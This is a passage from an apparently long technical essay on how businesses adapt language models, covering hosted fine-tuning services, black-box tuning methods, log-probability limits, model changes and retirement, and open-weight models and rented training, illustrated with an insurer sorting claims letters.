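Amazon lets customers train its Nova models through Bedrock, and in December 2025 it added reinforcement fine-tuning, starting with Nova 2 Lite. The same month it introduced Nova Forge, which lets customers start from an earlier stage of a Nova model's training and mix their data with Amazon's. This service goes further than OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning did and is closer to the custom model that OpenAI's staff built for Harvey. An insurer with decades of claims files might benefit from Nova Forge, but probably not for a simple task like sorting letters into three groups.

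Anthropic relied on Amazon instead of building its own public tuning service. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The Claude model that Amazon had opened to tuning in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku, which was small even when it was new, so customers were tuning a model much weaker than Anthropic's best.

| Company | Hosted fine-tuning in 2026 | Main restriction |
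|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini at the time of the May notice | Closed to new customers in May, to everyone from 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview | GPT-4o models for existing customers only |
| Google | Gemini models | Through Vertex AI only |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models and some from other companies | Tuned models run on Amazon's cloud |
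| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon | No public service of its own |

An insurer leaving OpenAI can upload the same letters to any of these providers that will accept it as a customer. It would have to train and test a new model, and the new provider could also end its service. To keep the trained weights, the insurer needs an open-weight model, which it can train on its own machines or through a rented service such as Tinker.

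## What the provider decides about outputs, versions and retirement

An insurer that can't fine-tune a hosted model has options beyond writing prompts. Researchers have developed ways to adapt a model without its weights, by searching for a better input or correcting the output probabilities. A customer can use these methods only if the provider's API accepts the inputs and returns the outputs they require. The provider also decides which version of the model handles requests and how long that version stays available, which affects whether the results last.

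### Searching for an input vector

A language model first turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, but it can also take vectors that don't correspond to real words. In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) put 50 such vectors in front of each text and searched for values that made the larger RoBERTa model label the texts correctly. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so they had 51,200 numbers to choose.

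Without the weights, a program can't calculate which way to move each number. It can only try different values and compare the results, which is hopeless with 51,200 numbers. Sun and colleagues therefore searched over a list z of only 500 numbers and calculated the input from it:

p = Az + p₀

Here p₀ is a starting set of vectors and A is a fixed grid of random numbers that turns 500 values into 51,200. The program looks for the z that minimises

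L(f(Az + p₀, X), Y)

where X is the training texts, Y is their correct labels, f gives the model's scores for the possible labels, and L is the error. The shortcut is less reckless than it looks. Earlier researchers had found that adjusting a few hundred numbers in a similar way could bring RoBERTa to about 90 percent of the performance it reached with full fine-tuning.

In each round, the program draws 20 random versions of z, tries each one on the model, and draws the next 20 near the versions with the lowest error. Sun and colleagues allowed 8,000 calls to the model, or 400 rounds. On film reviews, the search took about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card.

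With 16 labelled examples per category, the method averaged 83.9 on seven tasks, compared with 78.9 for full fine-tuning. But on three of the tasks, the search started from vectors the team had already trained on a large public dataset for a similar task. Without those pretrained vectors, the method averaged 73.0. Fine-tuning also did better at sorting news into four topics, the task most like sorting claims letters, with 86.4 percent compared with 81.5. An insurer with thousands of letters would have even more reason to prefer fine-tuning.

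The method also needs an API that accepts vectors, but commercial language model APIs generally accept text. Sun and colleagues tested it on a model they had downloaded. They showed how a provider could let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights, but an insurer using GPT-3 could not have used the method.

### Blending in the customer's own examples

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-Adapter*, corrected the model's output instead. The customer first builds a store from its own documents. For each position in the text, the store holds a vector representing the words so far and the word that came next. When the model predicts a word, a program finds the most similar passages in the store and works out a second set of probabilities from the words that followed them. It then blends the two sets:

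p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

p_LM is the model's probability for a word, p_kNN is the store's, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the store.

Suppose the insurer has stored its old letters, each followed by the clerk's decision, and a new letter describes water near a light fitting. The three closest old letters are at distances 1, 1 and 2. The clerks marked the first two "high" and the third "medium". Each letter has a weight of e^(−distance), so the weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14. Adding the weights for each label and dividing by the total gives 0.84 for "high" and 0.16 for "medium". With λ at 0.3, the blend is as follows.

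| Priority | Model | Store | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Low | 0.15 | 0 | 0.11 |

The answer changes from "medium" to "high". OpenAI's old classifications endpoint also looked up similar letters, but it put them in the prompt, and the model then produced the answer.

Huang and colleagues improved on a fixed λ by learning a separate value for each word in the vocabulary, because the store helps more with some words than others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They tested the smallest GPT-2 on a collection of novels, then repeated the test simulating an API that returns only the most likely words.

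| Probabilities visible | Model alone | Fixed blend | kNN-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Top 10 | 63.2 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Top 5 | 85.8 | 20.7 | 17.4 |
| Top 3 | 113.0 | 22.6 | 19.0 |
| Top 1 | 210.5 | 27.2 | 22.3 |

The first column exaggerates the damage, because Huang and colleagues divided the missing probability equally among tens of thousands of unlisted words. A better guess would have lowered all the figures. Even so, the adapted model with only the top probability visible did slightly worse than the unadapted model with all the probabilities visible. A provider that hides the other probabilities can therefore cancel out the whole benefit of adaptation.

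This would affect the letter-sorter less than a program that writes prose, because the sorter needs probabilities for only three words, and with a sensible prompt they will nearly always be in the top five. The insurer would still need vectors to compare its letters, though many providers sell those separately. Huang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did better than the adapter with more than a million tokens of training text, while the adapter did as well or better with fewer than 10,000. They hadn't tried the adapter on a hosted model.

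### Proxy-tuning

A customer can also fine-tune a small downloaded model and transfer the effect to a large hosted one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models together: the large one, a small one that they have tuned, and the same small one before tuning. Each model gives every possible next word a score, which the softmax function would normally turn into a probability. The program combines the scores first:

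p = softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned)

If tuning on the clerks' decisions raised the small model's score for "high" by 2, the program adds 2 to the large model's score for "high". The small models must use the same vocabulary as the large one. This is often possible even with a closed model, because companies such as OpenAI publish the code that splits text into tokens.

Liu and colleagues used 7-billion-weight models to steer the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. On average, this closed 88 percent of the gap between the untuned model and the version Meta had tuned for conversation, but the results varied widely by task. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 9.6 to 32.0 percent, while Meta's tuned version reached 51.8 percent. On questions that invite common misconceptions, 85.1 percent of the steered model's answers were both true and informative,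 compared with 79.6 percent for Meta's tuned version.

On a test of data-science programming, however, the small tuned model scored 53.6 percent on its own and 50.6 percent when it steered the large one. An insurer should therefore test its small model alone before combining the two. If the small model already sorts letters well, the insurer may not need the large one.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a hosted model, GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They asked it multiple-choice questions about later news, and the API returned probabilities for the five most likely words. Accuracy rose only from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, even though they had trained the small model on articles looked up for those very questions. They had to limit the test to one-token answers because the API did not allow them to choose a word and have the model continue from it. The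 insurer's letter sorting needs only a one-word answer, so it is one of the few jobs for which the method would have been practical.

### Log-probabilities in 2026

Since then, the leading providers have made log-probabilities harder to get. Detailed probabilities can reveal facts about a model that its provider wants to keep secret, so providers have a reason to limit them.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, returns none, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. With the rest of the GPT-6 family, customers have to switch off the model's reasoning to get them, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. They can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Sol.

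| Model | Can the customer switch reasoning off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

Google has gone further with Gemini. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer, J_Kvt, asked whether the absence of log-probabilities was a fault or a decision. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended, but gave no reason. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers reported errors from requests that had worked the day before.

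OpenAI's customers have had similar trouble with models that do support the feature. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one customer reported that requests to GPT-5.2 had stopped working a few days earlier. Another tested several models and found that GPT-5.2 returned one probability per word but failed when asked for two or more. The blend for the claims letters needs three. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer wanted log-probabilities to measure confidence in category labels, but got an empty list whenever the request also fixed the format of the answer. An insurer that accepts only "high", "medium" or "low" would want both the log-probabilities and the fixed format. Customers had to discover these problems themselves, though they look more like faults than policy.

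Log-probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons before answering. The label it writes depends on the reasoning before it, so the model may give "high" a probability near 1 even if a second attempt would have ended at "medium". The insurer can measure this variation by sending each letter ten times and counting the answers. With 2,000 tokens per letter, 500 letters a day and GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.10 per million input tokens, the input would cost a dollar a day, plus the cost of the reasoning. Ten answers are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.52 from 0.45, but they are enough to decide which letters a clerk should see. Losing the probabilities is therefore a nuisance for a simple sorter, whereas proxy-tuning and the kNN blend can't work without them.

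### Changes in GPT-4's behaviour

A customer who has adapted to a model's behaviour also needs that behaviour to stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its programs that passed a set of tests without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

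Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran those marks as part of the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks in a later version of their paper, 70 percent of the June programs passed, more than in March.

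The first draft had also tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the March version did roughly that and the June version had switched to the opposite guess. Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell to 51 percent. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked.

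The critics were right that the programming result didn't show a loss of ability. But a change in formatting alone can break a customer's software, as Narayanan and Kapoor also recognised. If the insurer's program expects the plain word "high" and a new version returns it in bold, the program will reject every letter until somebody notices.

Customers could have avoided this change by using a dated snapshot, a version whose name includes its date and which the provider promises not to replace with a newer one. OpenAI offered both versions of GPT-4 in this form. It kept the March version available for a long time. A developer's list in *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a forum thread started by Ash_Alliants, gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. OpenAI also offers model names that it reassigns to newer models. One is "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI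 has updated it several times in 2026 and recommends other models for finished products.

A hosted model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, three days after releasing them. It announced the repair, kept the models' names, and advised customers who send images to run their tests again. Few customers would object to the repair, but an insurer that had spent those three days adjusting its prompt for photographs of damage would have fitted the prompt to the faulty image handling.

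### Testing whether the model has changed

If the provider doesn't announce a change, the customer has to detect it from the answers. A model gives different answers to the same prompt from one run to the next, so comparing one old answer with one new one is useless. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The customer collects answers to a set of prompts, collects more answers to the same prompts later, and calculates the distance between the two collections:

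MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The variables x and x′ are two earlier answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two later ones, and E is an average over all pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. Suppose two earlier answers match in 12 places on average, two later ones also match in 12, and an earlier and a later one match in 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, it would be about 0.

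To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the customer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two piles, and recalculates the distance. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a distance that large. If it happens less than one time in twenty, the model has probably changed.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, for instance by storing the weights less precisely to save memory. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77.4 percent of the changes, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even though the prompts and the training data covered different subjects. Some changes were harder to detect, especially a slight loss of precision.

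Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as if the company had substituted another model. No test cost more than a dollar. (Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded one of the companies, whose endpoints all passed.) A different answer isn't necessarily a worse one, and the researchers found only a moderate link between how much an endpoint's answers differed and how much its accuracy on programming problems changed.

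Customers of GPT-6 or Claude have no published weights to compare with. They can test only whether the model has changed since they last collected answers, so they have to start collecting them before anything goes wrong. The insurer can run a simpler check using its sorted letters. If it sends the model the same few hundred every week, it will see whether accuracy has dropped, which matters more to it than a change in the model's style. The statistical test would be more useful for a chatbot, where the insurer has no list of correct answers.

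A provider could in principle prove mathematically that it had run a particular model. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model, which was too slow for a language model that answers in seconds.

### The end of Codex

In March 2023, OpenAI gave customers about three days' notice that it would close the API for Codex, its programming model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used it. Once the model was gone, nobody could repeat those experiments or compare a new method with the old results under the same conditions.

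Codex also let researchers compare models before and after instruction tuning, because OpenAI had made the first GPT-3.5 models by instruction tuning one version of it. No other hosted model could replace it for this purpose. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied through its access programme. This allowed some projects to continue, but researchers who wanted to check a published result now had to ask the company for permission.

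La Malfa and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment exactly even before a hosted model is withdrawn. Hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same input, and providers offer few settings for controlling this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't let customers adjust the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Researchers can deal with random variation by running more trials, but only while the model is available.

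### The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had first removed the model in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Many of them had grown attached to its conversational style.

API customers could keep using GPT-4o for another eleven months through its dated snapshots, which weren't available to people who used it only through ChatGPT. Customers in the thread that Ash_Alliants started were confused because OpenAI was closing a version called "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February but keeping the snapshots. That version was a copy of whatever ChatGPT was running, which OpenAI offered for experiments. An insurer that had built its chatbot on it lost access four days after the public lost GPT-4o, while an insurer using a snapshot from August 2024 had until January 2027.

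### Notice periods

OpenAI now publicly promises customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for image generators and specialised variants, such as those for programming. It may retire models with "preview" in their names with only two weeks' notice, and advises against using them for important work unless the customer can switch quickly. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons.

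This is much more notice than three days. OpenAI also emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and their software can look up a model's shutdown date automatically. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although both appear to be generally available models. Its published timetable doesn't explain the difference. An insurer that had relied on the promise of six months would have had half that time to switch models.

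The time between a version's date and its shutdown has also varied a lot.

| Version | Date in its name | Shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |

A list of scheduled shutdowns includes the newer models that OpenAI is retiring early but omits those it may keep for years. Still, an insurer that took four months to test and approve GPT-5.4 nano would get only eight months of use from it.

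### What it costs to change models

Changing the model's name in the software takes a minute, but checking that everything still works takes much longer. Suppose the insurer tests its old model and the replacement on 1,000 sorted letters, and each gets 950 right. The two models may still make different mistakes. If they share only 20 of their 50 errors, the new model gets 30 letters wrong that the old one got right. Some of these may be urgent letters of a kind the clerks had stopped checking because the old model handled them well. The insurer also has to reset its cut-offs for doubtful letters, because predictions given a probability of 0.8 may be right more often with one model than with the other.

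The replacement may also need a different prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI told customers that they often didn't need to specify every step for GPT-5.6 because it was better at working out what a user wanted. An October version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists that advice among the instructions for older models. It warns that GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks after GPT-5.6, is more likely to stop and ask a question where earlier models would have made an assumption. An insurer whose program processes letters overnight would have to add instructions to carry on without asking, since nobody is there to answer.

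OpenAI also warns that GPT-6 Astra gives more weight to instructions in any files it can read, and recommends checking those files for conflicts. The model tends to use lists and tables, so a customer who wants letters in plain paragraphs has to ask for them. Some settings from older models no longer work, including temperature when reasoning is on. OpenAI provides suggested prompts for most of these problems and a tool that makes many of the changes automatically. These should save programmers a good deal of time, but neither shows whether the model still sorts the insurer's letters correctly.

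Providers retire interfaces as well as models. OpenAI closed its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots and similar tools, on 26 August 2026, and customers had to move to two newer interfaces. An insurer that kept the same model and prompt would still have had to rewrite the program around them.

In return, customers usually get a better model, and it can be much cheaper. GPT-6 Luna would read an insurer's 500 letters a day, at 2,000 tokens each, for ten cents a day. But even a free model would save an insurer this small less in a year than it costs to have someone spend a day testing the replacement. Frequent retirement suits large customers better, because those with millions of requests a day gain much more from lower prices and have staff who can handle the change.

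### Keeping old versions

A dated snapshot protects customers from unannounced changes for as long as it exists, and a notice period gives them time to prepare for its retirement. Neither helps a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from five years ago, or an insurer whose policyholder complains in 2028 about a decision from 2025.

A customer could use a retired model for longer by renting dedicated machines from OpenAI, but the cost would make sense only for one with a lot of traffic. Providers would serve researchers better by keeping old versions on a research API, as Bucknall and Trager proposed, because several groups could then share the cost of one model.

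In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a model is cheap compared with serving it. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If other providers did the same, a court, a regulator or a historian could at least ask them to run an old model again, which would be impossible if the weights had been deleted.

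The promise doesn't give customers any right to use the stored model, and the company would have to keep or rebuild the software that ran it. An insurer that may have to justify its decisions should therefore save each letter, the full prompt, the model's answer and the name of the version used. It can then show what the model answered in 2025, but it can't find out why by sending the letter again with one fact changed.

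## Open-weight models and rented training: adaptation outside the provider's control

An insurer that holds a model's weights can rerun a disputed letter years later, and nobody else can retire its copy of the model. But for more than two years after GPT-3 appeared, the models an insurer could download were either much smaller than GPT-3 or too large for it to run.

### GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM

EleutherAI, then a loose group of volunteers, set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. In June 2021 it published GPT-J, which had 6 billion weights and performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size. GPT-J took up 12 gigabytes, so it could run on a good gaming graphics card, but fully fine-tuning it required several times as much memory.

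Meta's OPT followed in May 2022, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Researchers could download the smaller versions but had to apply to Meta for the largest, and the licence ruled out commercial use. In July the makers of BLOOM let anyone download its 176 billion weights, which were trained on text in 46 human languages.

These releases mainly helped researchers who wanted to look inside a model of GPT-3's size. BLOOM takes up about 350 gigabytes, so an insurer would have needed as many processors as it would for GPT-3. Neither OPT nor BLOOM came with instruction tuning at first, while OpenAI's customers had been using InstructGPT since January. The insurer would have had full control of BLOOM but probably worse results than it got from the API.

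### LLaMA and Alpaca

Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, were smaller than GPT-3 but trained on much more text. They had between 7 and 65 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, for non-commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had a copy.

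LLaMA continued documents, like the original GPT-3, so it still needed instruction tuning. OpenAI had hired 40 contractors for that. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, which borrowed the results of their work:

1. The team took 175 tasks that people had written, each with an instruction and an answer.
2. It showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model that already followed instructions, and had it write more. This produced 52,000 examples and cost less than $500.
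3. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them for three hours on eight data-centre processors, for less than $100.

In a blind comparison, the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, and the judges had built Alpaca. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) later found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that training on a stronger model's outputs copies its style much better than its knowledge. Raters liked the imitations, but on most tests of facts and skill the imitations hardly improved on the untuned model.

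The insurer could not have used Alpaca in its business, because Meta's licence forbade commercial use and OpenAI's terms forbade customers to build competing models from its outputs. Meta removed the first obstacle in July 2023 with Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier.

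### QLoRA: fine-tuning on one processor

Fully fine-tuning the largest LLaMA takes about 12 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight itself, two for the direction to move it, and eight for running averages that steady the adjustments. For 65 billion weights, the total is 780 gigabytes. Training a LoRA adapter instead keeps the original weights fixed, which eliminates most of the extra ten bytes per weight, but the original weights still take up 130 gigabytes.

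*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrank the fixed part by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the method needs some care.

The program cuts the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block. It then rounds the result to the nearest of 16 levels, which are closer together around zero because most weights are small. Suppose the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08. A weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25, which rounds to a level of about 0.246. When the program needs the weight again, it multiplies that level by 0.08 and gets about 0.0197.

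During training, the program expands each block to 16 bits just before using it and adjusts only the adapter, which it keeps at higher precision. The adapter can therefore learn to make up for some of the rounding.

The 65 billion weights now took up 32.5 gigabytes. The scale for each block would have added another 4 gigabytes in total, but Dettmers and colleagues compressed the scales too, to about 1 gigabyte. With the adapter and working memory, the whole job fitted on one 48-gigabyte processor. A model with 33 billion weights fitted on a 24-gigabyte gaming card.

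In tests, QLoRA matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. The best chatbot trained with it took 24 hours on one processor and reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions. However, GPT-4 graded the answers and tended to score the first one higher, so the result doesn't show that the two were equally good. The memory figures matter more to the insurer. In 2018 it could fine-tune one of the best models in existence on a single graphics card, and by mid-2023 it could at least do so with one of the best downloadable models.

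### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Mistral Large 4

The leading open-weight models have since outgrown the single processor again.

| Model | Developer | Weights published in 2026 | Total weights | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November | 2.8 trillion | About 104 billion |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 29 October | About 1 trillion | 49 billion |

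The sizes come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) and two articles from the German AI news site KIberblick, *Amazon Ergo* (2026) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026). All three models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many parallel parts. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need a different part. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 1.4 terabytes.

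Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up its score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, since it increases daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

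These figures may overstate how well the open models perform. Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores on public programming tests and on a private test built from work in its own businesses.

| Model | DeepSWE, public (percent) | Amazon's private test (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 |
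| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 |

The two best open models beat both closed ones on the public test but trail them by 15 points or more on the private test. Amazon isn't a neutral judge, since it has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude through Bedrock. But it also had good reason to choose a test that suits its own model, Ergo, which still trails both closed models on the private test, so their lead is probably real. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a similar pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

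A lag of either length hardly matters for a task like sorting letters, because models from years ago could already do it. The lag matters more to a company that sells a programming assistant.

### Why companies publish weights

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers after three days because demand was so high. Publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). By 30 July, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 through Fireworks, an American hosting company (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

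Moonshot was also asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3 services, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

Amazon and Mistral protect themselves in a similar way. Ergo's licence lets anyone fine-tune, share and sell the model, but a company with total revenue above $20 million in twelve months needs a separate contract to offer it to others over an API. Mistral's licence is also free until the user sells model hosting. Neither restriction applies to an insurer that uses a model to sort its own letters. Publishing weights on these terms wins users without giving rival cloud companies a free product. OpenAI avoided that commercial danger in 2020 by keeping GPT-3 private.

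Mistral first offered Large 4 only through an API. In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Franzen (2026) reported that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before it published the weights. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, though that one took nine months.

### Tinker

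Tuning a trillion-weight model takes dozens of processors and people who know how to keep them working together. In October 2025 Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a service that rents out both. The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Thinking Machines does the heavy calculations on its own processors.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists four main calls: forward_backward, optim_step, sample and save_state. For the insurer, a simplified training program would look like this.

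```
for batch in batches(sorted_letters, size=32, passes=3):
    forward_backward(batch, loss)
    optim_step(learning_rate)

answers = sample(test_letters)
save_state("letters-1")
```

The first call sends 32 letters and the clerks' decisions to Thinking Machines. Its processors calculate the probabilities the model gives to the labels and the resulting loss, then work backwards to find how each adapter weight should change to reduce the loss. The second call then changes the weights.

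The third call gets answers from the newly trained model, so the insurer can check them against letters it kept out of training. The last call saves the adapter and the training state, so the insurer can resume training if new letters arrive.

For reinforcement learning, the program calls sample first, scores the answers by any rule the insurer likes, and builds the scores into the loss.

The insurer can also choose a loss that fits its business. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. If an urgent letter gets 0.6 for "high", the loss is 0.51, however the model divides the remaining 0.4. But an urgent letter marked "low" may wait for weeks, while one marked "medium" waits a few days. The insurer could set the cost of the first mistake at 10 and the second at 2, and train on the expected cost:

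cost = 2 × p(medium) + 10 × p(low)

If the model gives "medium" a probability of 0.3 and "low" 0.1, the loss is 1.6. If those probabilities are swapped, the loss is 3.2, so training pushes harder against "low", the worse mistake. A customer who uploads example answers to OpenAI can't set penalties this way, because OpenAI supplies the loss function, though reinforcement fine-tuning comes closer to allowing it.

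| | Uploading a file to OpenAI | Tinker | Training on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Insurer, subject to OpenAI's screening | Insurer | Insurer |
| Loss | OpenAI | Insurer | Insurer |
| Hardware | OpenAI | Thinking Machines | Insurer |
| Trained weights | OpenAI keeps them | Insurer can download them | Insurer |

The difference in the last row matters most. Tinker trains open-weight models, so the insurer can download both the adapter and the base model it depends on, and run them with another host. If Thinking Machines closed Tinker, the insurer would lose a convenient way to train models but would still have its letter-sorter.

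Tinker trains only LoRA adapters and can't change all of a model's weights. Thinking Machines said at the launch that this lowers the cost by letting several customers' training runs share the same processors. An insurer using Tinker would also still send its claimants' letters to another company's computers. Early users included a Princeton team that trained models to prove theorems and a chemistry group at Stanford. These researchers already knew how to write a training loop, and an insurer without such staff would find OpenAI's upload form much easier.

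### Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines published its own model, Inkling, as a base for customization. It has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, quotes the company's admission that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company recommended it because it handles images and sound, reasons efficiently and can be tuned by customers on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* presents the release as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can make their own.

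Inkling, like BERT, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a hosting company of any size can offer it without a contract. An insurer could tune it on Tinker, download the result and choose among the companies that serve it.

Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Alpaca's makers had earlier trained it on a closed model's outputs, against the owner's terms. According to KIberblick, Ergo's licence has no rule about training other models on Ergo's outputs.

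### Companies that train their own

Cursor, which makes an editor for programmers, is the best-known company to build a product this way. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a programming model, without saying which model it was based on. A user noticed "kimi" in the model's internal name, and Cursor confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to train the finished model, and that Cursor had done the rest.

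On a test Cursor designed itself, its Composer 2 model scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for the previous version, Composer 1.5. These scores don't separate the effect of Cursor's training from that of the base model, Kimi K2.5. But Cursor could adapt Kimi K2.5 in ways that no closed provider would have allowed with a model of similar strength. Cognition, another programming company, said in October 2025 that it had built its SWE-1.5 model on an open-weight base, which it didn't name.

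Checkr, an American background-check firm, had a job much closer to the insurer's. It had to sort criminal charges into 230 categories, and simple software could handle all but the most difficult 2 percent. For those, Checkr fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own records. Predibase, which hosted the model, reported in 2024 that it was right on 90 percent of the difficult cases and cost a fifth as much as GPT-4. Predibase was advertising its service, but one would expect a small tuned model to do well on a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples.

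### The same model at different hosts

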